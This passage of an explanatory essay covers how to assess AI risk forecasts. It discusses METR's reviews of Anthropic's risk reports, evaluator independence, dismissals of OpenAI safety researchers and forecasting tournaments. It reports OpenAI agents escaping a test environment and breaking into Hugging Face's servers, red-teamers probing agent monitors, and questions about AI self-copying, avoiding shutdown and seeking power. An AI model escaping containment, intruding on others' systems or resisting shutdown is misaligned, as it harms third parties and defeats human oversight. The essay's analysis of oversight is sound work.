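METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone, but by then it had its own test results, and there were no public reports of the model automating a key field. The test results are stronger evidence than the lack of public reports, since a company might not announce that a model had automated its research.

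METR reviewed both Anthropic's public report and the revisions it expected Anthropic to make. Its criticism had led to some revision, but in the updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

In November 2026, METR published a much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) summarises its main result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems). Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. This was substantial acceleration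 without full automation, a possibility that METR had said six months earlier was missing from Anthropic's argument.

### The dispute over a threshold

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-driven research. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the deeper study and thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

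This disagreement was about the recent past. METR had interviewed staff and seen a private version of the report, data on training and computing power, scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. It could still say only that the threshold had plausibly been crossed. METR said that much of the evidence could reasonably be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Forecasts about AI thresholds can therefore be hard to resolve even after the date has passed.

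Outside readers have to take more on trust. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusions from it.

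METR's review of the misalignment section was much smaller. Jurkovic and colleagues called it "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal report. After hearing from Anthropic, they made minor changes to wording and method but kept all their conclusions. A reader told only that "METR reviewed the August report" could easily assume that both sections got the same scrutiny.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, Anthropic disclosed in the August report that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests. It then raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The gap was one of the most important facts in the report, and reviewers could not have found it by examining the text alone. Disclosing it is evidence of the team's honesty,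 but the gap also gives readers reason to doubt the team's earlier assurances.

### What laws and codes require

Most of these reviews were voluntary, but that is starting to change. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead require large developers to publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws also require developers to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

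An auditor can use a company's published framework to check whether it ran the tests it promised, got the approvals it described and reported incidents on time. Two competent auditors should usually agree on the answers, whereas graders in the experiments on intelligence reports agreed less often when they judged reasoning. But a company could pass every check and still be wrong about the danger, because it had promised the wrong tests or drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

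METR's May review shows how much checking procedure can differ from checking evidence. An auditor of procedure would have flagged the missing answer that Anthropic counted as a "no", and the company could have fixed it quickly, but the survey would still have been weak evidence. If the Illinois auditors check only whether companies followed their own frameworks, they will find errors like the miscounted answer but miss problems like the survey's weakness as evidence.

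The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closer to a review of substance. Companies that sign it agree to model and estimate serious risks and, in most cases, to let qualified outsiders test their models as well. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act still binds companies that don't sign.

The code also requires signatories to make forecasts. They sort risks into tiers and must estimate when they will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions. This could give graders a dated forecast from the people best placed to make one, which risk reports rarely offer.

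Scoring those forecasts would be awkward, though. The company can influence the outcome by speeding up or delaying the model. It also defines the tiers and may change them before the forecast resolves. Anthropic's August report, for example, listed updated thresholds for both automated research and new biological and chemical weapons. New evidence can justify such changes, but a grader would need to score each forecast against the definition in force when the company made it, and someone other than the company would need to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

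Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. People outside the company would then make the most important judgment, which is how much risk is too much. The experts would still have to audit probabilities for events that have never happened.

### Who pays, who grants access and who edits

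Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements for outside evaluators and says they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Refusing fees removes another conflict of interest. METR was not paid for its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it has little need for developers' fees. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will take no payment for its six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, although OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and workspace.

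Outside reviewers can depend on AI developers socially as well as financially. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away METR's authority at any time.

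METR's May review counts against the stronger version of this charge, that METR is captive to Anthropic, because a captive reviewer probably wouldn't have announced that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. METR can't compel Anthropic to hand over documents, and an evaluator is much less useful to the public if it loses access. Mowshowitz would like Congress to demand the unredacted study of Anthropic's research, which METR has no power to publish.

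OpenAI's choice of evaluators raises a different conflict of interest. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role, mainly helping OpenAI's own researchers, looks a lot like contract work. It would be a mistake to count its findings as an outside audit.

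The terms of a review determine how much readers should trust its verdict. The terms in the table come from the reviewers' own accounts, including METR (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| Review | What reviewers can see | What the company can do to the findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days of access to the model | Review and edit the text |
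| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part (it did neither) |
| METR on automated research at Anthropic, November 2026 | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Redact anything not already public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months from late 2026 | Selected models, training data and staff | Request redactions of confidential information, and decline to confirm what staff have said |
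| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from December 2026 | A handful of models, selected tests and safety case documents | Request redactions, and keep findings about internal-only models from the public |

If a company can block critical reviews, the public will see a disproportionate share of favorable ones. An endorsement issued under a veto is therefore weaker evidence than one issued without it, even if the company never used the veto. Criticism doesn't lose value in this way, because the company could have blocked it and didn't. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an industry-wide pilot assessment, avoided the problem because the participating companies had no right to approve it. However, METR said it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability".

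The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a significant limitation. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Transluce will be able to study at least one internal-only model, but only OpenAI and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see its findings.

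Reviewers have won some useful protections. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI can't demand a redaction from Apollo simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce will publish a record of what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers would at least find out if OpenAI withheld the data needed to test the company's most important claim.

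### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on employees to tell them what the documents leave out. This is partly why OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, drew so much attention in October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently.

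OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't publish the details or connect the dismissals to METR.

The researchers give a different account. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak recalled being told, though not in writing, that the reason was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang was told that the offence was opening an executive's email, and answered that OpenAI had granted the access for recruiting work and that the IT department had never acted on a request to remove it. Balesni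 believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter published on October 8, they denied leaking to the press or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. A researcher doing sincere safety work can break a confidentiality rule that a company enforces mainly against people it finds inconvenient. OpenAI could settle part of the dispute by letting an independent body examine the evidence in confidence.

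For reviewers, the dismissals' effect on other employees may matter more than the truth about these three. The letter warned that the dismissals were making staff afraid to speak. If so, an evaluator who interviews twenty people and hears no complaints learns less than they would have before the dismissals. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much narrower access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, but that doesn't settle whether auditors' access was narrowed.

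OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, found that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

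OpenAI replied that no standards for such reviews exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. A company has legitimate reasons to control who discusses its secrets, but an employee who thinks the risk team has made a mistake is unlikely to say so if the company will hear about it first. There is no evidence that the dismissals caused these restrictions.

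### What a reviewer could learn about the example unit

Suppose the example unit and its rival both opened their files to a reviewer. The reviewer might find that each had estimated the yearly risk in judgment B by multiplying three probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Example unit | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Someone, or an AI system itself, attempts an attack that could kill more than a million people | 30% | 10% |
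| The safeguards fail | 50% | 10% |
| The attack kills more than a million people | 20% | 10% |
| **All three** | **3%** | **0.1%** |

The reviewer could now test one of the disagreements without waiting for a disaster. A METR staff member, for example, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with a researcher from another organisation, also found some. If tests like these persuaded the rival unit that safeguards would fail half the time, its estimate would rise to 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5%, and the gap between the two units would shrink from a factor of thirty to a factor of six.

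The reviewer would also learn something about the rival's judgment from how it responded. A team that changes its number when a test goes against it, or reports its own mistakes, shows habits that should help with questions nobody can test. Refusing to change the number, or finding a reason to raise another one instead, would be a bad sign. But the two remaining disagreements are about how often people or AI systems will attempt such attacks and how many of those attacks will kill on a huge scale. The reviewer has no experiment for either, and may be no better at guessing than the teams. Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff had not expected AI to speed up research substantially until their own study of Anthropic found that it had.

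## Using short-range questions to judge long-range forecasters

Judgment B won't resolve for decades, but a grader could instead score the example unit and its rival on proxy questions about the next year or two. A proxy question resolves soon and stands in for one that resolves late or never. Judgment A, about a benchmark, could be one, because a unit that misjudges how fast AI is improving may also misjudge the danger.

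Trusting a team's long-range forecasts because of its short-range scores requires two premises:

1. Skill carries over, so people who forecast near events well also forecast distant ones well.
2. The near questions are relevant, so their answers bear on the distant outcome.

Superforecasters earned their title mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within months, and their skill may not extend to forecasts about AI in 2100. Benchmark questions are about AI, but two people can agree on every benchmark score for the next five years and still disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

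### What a single early sign can show

Suppose a forecaster gives a long-run danger a probability of 10%. An early sign has a 60% chance of appearing if the danger is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't. The forecaster should therefore give the sign a probability of

0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.33.

If the sign appears, the estimate of the danger rises to 0.06/0.33, or about 18%. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.04/0.67, or about 6%.

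A grader can score the 33% as soon as the deadline for the sign passes, but can't use the outcome to score the 60% and the 30%, which link the sign to the danger. Another forecaster might think the sign has a 33% chance whether or not the danger is coming. Both forecasters would get the same score, but the second should keep their estimate of the danger at 10% whether or not the sign appears.

Suppose a colleague accepts the 60% and the 30% but puts the danger at 1%. The colleague's forecast for the sign is then 30.3%, so a tenfold disagreement about the danger shrinks to less than three percentage points on the question a grader can score. If the sign appears, it favours the first forecaster by only 1.09 to 1 (0.33/0.303).

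The sign may not bring the two forecasters closer together either. If it appears, their estimates rise to 18% and 2%, and the gap grows from 9 percentage points to 16. If it doesn't appear, their estimates fall to 6% and 0.6%. Each forecaster expects these rises and falls to balance out, so a sign narrows the gap on average only if they disagree about how likely it is to appear.

### How researchers look for proxy questions

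*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Anyone can check the answer to a question about next year, but that answer may have little to do with human extinction, and nobody can resolve questions about extinction itself in time to help. The researchers propose two ways of finding questions that balance the two.

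The simpler approach is to collect a cluster of early signs. In 2015, experts nominated three signs for a scenario in which rapid advances in AI disrupt white-collar work by about 2040. They looked for signs that were strongly connected to the scenario but only weakly to one another, since otherwise the second and third would mostly repeat the first. The choice of signs still depends on the experts' hunches.

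A conditional tree makes more of the reasoning explicit. It breaks the path to a long-run outcome into a sequence of earlier events, and forecasters estimate the probability of each event given the ones before it. One of the researchers' examples starts with a 50% chance that AI will score above 70% on a software engineering test by 2030. The chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% a year by 2045 is 45% if AI reaches that score and 10% if it doesn't. At the ends of the branches, the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2070 ranges from 1% to 20%. Their example of a useless tree starts with whether the Red Sox win the World Series, which doesn't change any of the later probabilities.

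Karger and colleagues grade a branching point by its evidence ratio. Leaving out a small constant in the denominator, the formula is

evidence ratio = gap between the average forecasts on the two branches ÷ average spread of the forecasts within a branch.

Suppose a panel's estimates of a danger average 16% if a sign appears and 4% if it doesn't, with standard deviations of 6 and 2 percentage points. Dividing the 12-point gap between the averages by the mean standard deviation of 4 points gives a ratio of 3. A high ratio means the panelists think the sign matters a lot and largely agree about what it would mean. They could all be wrong, because no outcome has tested their estimates.

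Useful questions also need a realistic chance of ending in either a yes or a no. The researchers point out that a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would make nuclear extinction seem far more likely, but they give it a probability below 0.001%. Small naval clashes in the South China Sea are much more likely but would barely change anyone's estimate.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on AI. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned the signs the interviewees suggested into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's value of information, which is high only if the event would change minds and has a fair chance of happening.

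The new questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The table gives the value of the top questions as a percentage of the maximum possible for any question.

| Question | Value |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away rights or assets from many of a country's citizens | 3.55% |
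| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI system that is seeking power | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% |
| Best question from the forecasting websites | 0.28% |

The top two questions describe AI disasters. The second would resolve "yes" if, for example, AI systems froze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. Such questions are informative but make poor early warnings, because the harm has begun by the time the answer is "yes". The experts put more weight than the superforecasters on AI's abilities and on whether developers had aligned AI.

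The eight superforecasters worked quickly on unusually difficult questions. People also may not change their minds in the way they predict, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking whether they do once the questions begin to resolve in 2030. The method takes a lot of work, so a small risk team would probably need a version with fewer interviews and questions.

### The 22-person study of AI risk

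Proxy questions would be especially useful if they could settle the dispute between people who think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe and people who think it very unlikely. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people from each camp to work together to find such questions. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the wider effective altruism community. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters.

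Over eight weeks in the spring of 2023, the participants read background material, debated online and by video, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The main forecast was the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said something other than the discussions had changed their minds. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

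The two sides understood each other well enough to summarise each other's arguments. They also searched for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between their forecasts by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

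This doesn't mean that all the questions were uninformative to the people answering them. At least half of the participants in each group had a question worth at least 5–10% as much to them as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. The researchers illustrate a question of that strength with two imaginary people:

| | Estimate now | Chance of the event | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
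|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

Both groups would change their estimates substantially, but in response to different events. The questions that would most change the concerned group's estimates were mostly about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems harmfully seeking power. News that reassured one group could therefore have little effect on the other. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI's abilities get much of the attention in public debate, but they would not greatly change either group's estimates.

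The researchers also suggest a more general reason the search fell short. If a single question could remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. Much of the dispute also seems to concern events after 2030. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that powerful AI, defined as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, would arrive by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave fairly similar probabilities, 40% and 30%, to a broader set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years.

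The study came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. The sceptics had said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theoretical arguments would. The institute could learn a lot by asking all 22 participants again now and comparing how their views have changed with how they predicted they would change.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

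The largest direct test of the first premise comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some questions resolve within a few years and others in 2100.

Participants first forecast alone. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, they then joined groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and the organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group. Participants could revise their forecasts after each round of discussion. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For questions that would not resolve in time, the organisers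 also measured how well participants predicted each other's forecasts.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion brought experts and superforecasters hardly any closer, and that the experts remained more pessimistic, especially about AI.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

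| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

If the four outcomes were independent, a grader could multiply the ratios between the two columns and get odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If they had a single common cause, the odds would be closer to those from one typical question, about 3 to 1.

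Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which helped their scores on AI and hurt their scores on climate.

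Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. A comparison sample of the educated public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly the 3rd percentile. The tournament therefore supports preferring both superforecasters and experts to the educated public, but gives little reason to choose one of those two groups over the other.

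However, neither kind of specialist beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change formula, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suits such formulas. A grader should still include both formulas in any contest between risk teams, because a team that can't beat them hasn't yet shown that its analysis adds anything.

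### What the missing correlation means

The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants had different views about the risks by 2100. The correlations between short-run accuracy and the various long-run risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so neither camp in the AI debate can claim that the better forecasters are on its side.

The institute's comparison does not show that short-run skill is useless for long-run forecasting, because it compared accuracy with opinions about 2100, and nobody yet knows which opinions are right. Suppose the true risk is near the middle of the participants' estimates. The better forecasters might then cluster around it, while the worse ones made most of the extreme guesses, both high and low. The correlation between accuracy and estimated risk would be zero even though skill carried over. Graders could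 check whether long-run estimates vary less among the more accurate participants, as this explanation predicts.

Noise could also hide a real relationship. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and estimates of AI risk is 0.3, and lasting skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in scores on the 38 questions. Researchers should then expect to see a correlation of 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so researchers would have roughly an even chance of detecting the relationship. The 0.3 and the quarter are plausible guesses.

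The participants were also all fairly good forecasters. A short test can still identify weaker forecasters even if it fails to rank people within such a group.

The second premise poses the more serious problem for settling the AI debate this way. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that people who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. If the two camps make similar forecasts for the next three years, scoring those forecasts can't show which camp is right about 2100.

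The researchers suspect that people look for evidence to support their existing views, and do so more freely when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. That may be right, but some concerned participants may have expected danger only once AI far exceeds human abilities. In that case, they would have had no reason to make unusual forecasts about 2025.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, and the groups disagree on some of them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

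### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Researchers have scored very few forecasts over several decades, partly because older ones are often too vague to score. Open Philanthropy says in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that even a study it commissioned on long-range forecasts was difficult to learn from.

A small exception began in 1988, when Tetlock asked 13 people which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions and also predicted changes to national borders. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the answers after the last deadline passed in 2022. The table shows the average Brier scores. The baseline is a forecaster who always predicts the rate at which such changes actually happened, a rate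 nobody could have known at the time.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: baseline | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Nuclear specialists made more accurate forecasts than the others at both five and 25 years. At 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the others. Specialists on borders and secession had no such lead at any range, and errors on their subject grew about 2.5 times as fast as errors on nuclear questions. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that accuracy fades more slowly for people who do better early on, which partly supports the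 first premise.

The support is limited, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly became nuclear powers in the period. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. AI has changed faster, so AI risk teams may lose accuracy sooner than the nuclear specialists did.

The same study's forecasts of nuclear war are closer to judgment B. In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. Their better score doesn't help in choosing between the two groups' long-range forecasts, because those were almost the same for 50 years (29% and 30%) and 100 years (40% and 42%).

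A war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that the specialists would then have averaged a Brier score of 0.85 on the 10- and 25-year forecasts, and the others 0.73. A single event could likewise reverse the rival unit's lead on judgment B in quiet years.

### Recent records of AI forecasters

Forecasters now have several years of scored predictions about AI, and most of their errors were underestimates of progress. Sarma and colleagues describe a contest that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran on benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. By the second year the machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. This suggests that knowledge of the subject helped people learn from their mistakes, although the contest covered only a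 few benchmarks.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeats such questions with experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), panel member Benjamin Todd compared a range of forecasts, from LEAP and elsewhere, with events in October 2026.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
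| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

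Todd's forecasts for the two tests were too low, even though they were higher than most other people's. The biggest miss was in mathematics. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026.

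In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did better. AI company leaders came closest, though they were slightly too optimistic: developments they predicted within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Before 2025, few people would have picked them as the best forecasters, since they profit from excitement about AI.

The ranking is weaker evidence of skill than it looks. When almost everything moves faster than expected, the person who always predicts the fastest change comes first, even if they can't tell which things will speed up. That habit can fail, as it did in the tournament, where the experts who expected rapid change were further off on climate technology. A forecaster deserves more credit for also predicting what would stay the same. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment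 by now. Todd also judged Todd's own forecasts, though most of the article is about where they went wrong.

Todd gives two reasons for the misses, and other teams could check their own work for both. First, forecasters were unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so their forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, they read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. Under steady progress, a rise from 2% to 4% on a difficult test is comparable to a later rise from 10% to 20%, so small early gains can come shortly before very large ones. Todd says correcting these mistakes by the end of 2025 made later forecasts more accurate. A grader could look for this kind of improvement in a risk team within a year or two.

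The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has one of the better records. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that many readers considered extreme. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario. *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

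In November 2026 the group moved its forecasts sharply earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The group's main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

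Graders should be able to score that last forecast in January 2028, if they agree beforehand on what counts as virtually all tasks. If AI hasn't reached that level, the logarithmic penalty will be 0.43 for an author who said 35% and 1.05 for one who said 65%. If it has, the penalties will be reversed. The result will help graders judge how well the authors predict the timing of AI progress, but it will be much less useful for judging how well they assess its danger. In the 22-person study, people who almost agreed on the chance of powerful AI by 2100 still gave probabilities that it would cause a catastrophe that differed by a factor of more than 100.

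### Choosing questions for the two units

Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. A grader comparing the example unit with its rival should choose questions on which the two clearly disagree for reasons connected with judgment B. A good place to start is the probability that safeguards would fail during an attack, which the two put at 50% and 10%.

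Suppose the grader asks both units whether outside testers will break through the safeguards of each of the next ten leading models within three weeks. The example unit says 60% for each model and its rival says 20%. If the testers succeed with six of the ten, the evidence favours the example unit by

(0.6/0.2)⁶ × (0.4/0.8)⁴ ≈ 46 to 1,

assuming that the ten results are independent. Developers copy one another's safeguards, so the real figure would be lower. It would still probably be far more than the grader could learn from another year without a disaster, which favours the rival by 1.03 to 1.

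The test would show which unit understands safeguards better, and a government would have good reason to prefer the example unit on similar questions. But if the government also trusted that unit's forecasts of how often attacks will happen and how deadly they will be, it would be relying on the first premise. The tournament provided no support for that premise, and the nuclear forecasts provided only a little.

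## Scoring forecasts by agreement and consistency

No short-range test can show whether the example unit or its rival is right about how often people will attempt catastrophic attacks. On questions like that, a grader can compare forecasts with other forecasts instead of with events, either by rewarding forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will say or by checking whether a team's own probabilities are consistent with each other. Both methods give a grade within days.

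### How reciprocal scoring works

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a way of paying forecasters for agreement:

1. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records on questions that have resolved.
2. The organiser divides them into two separate panels.
3. Each person forecasts the answer to a question, which may be about the distant future.
4. The organiser pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other panel's median.

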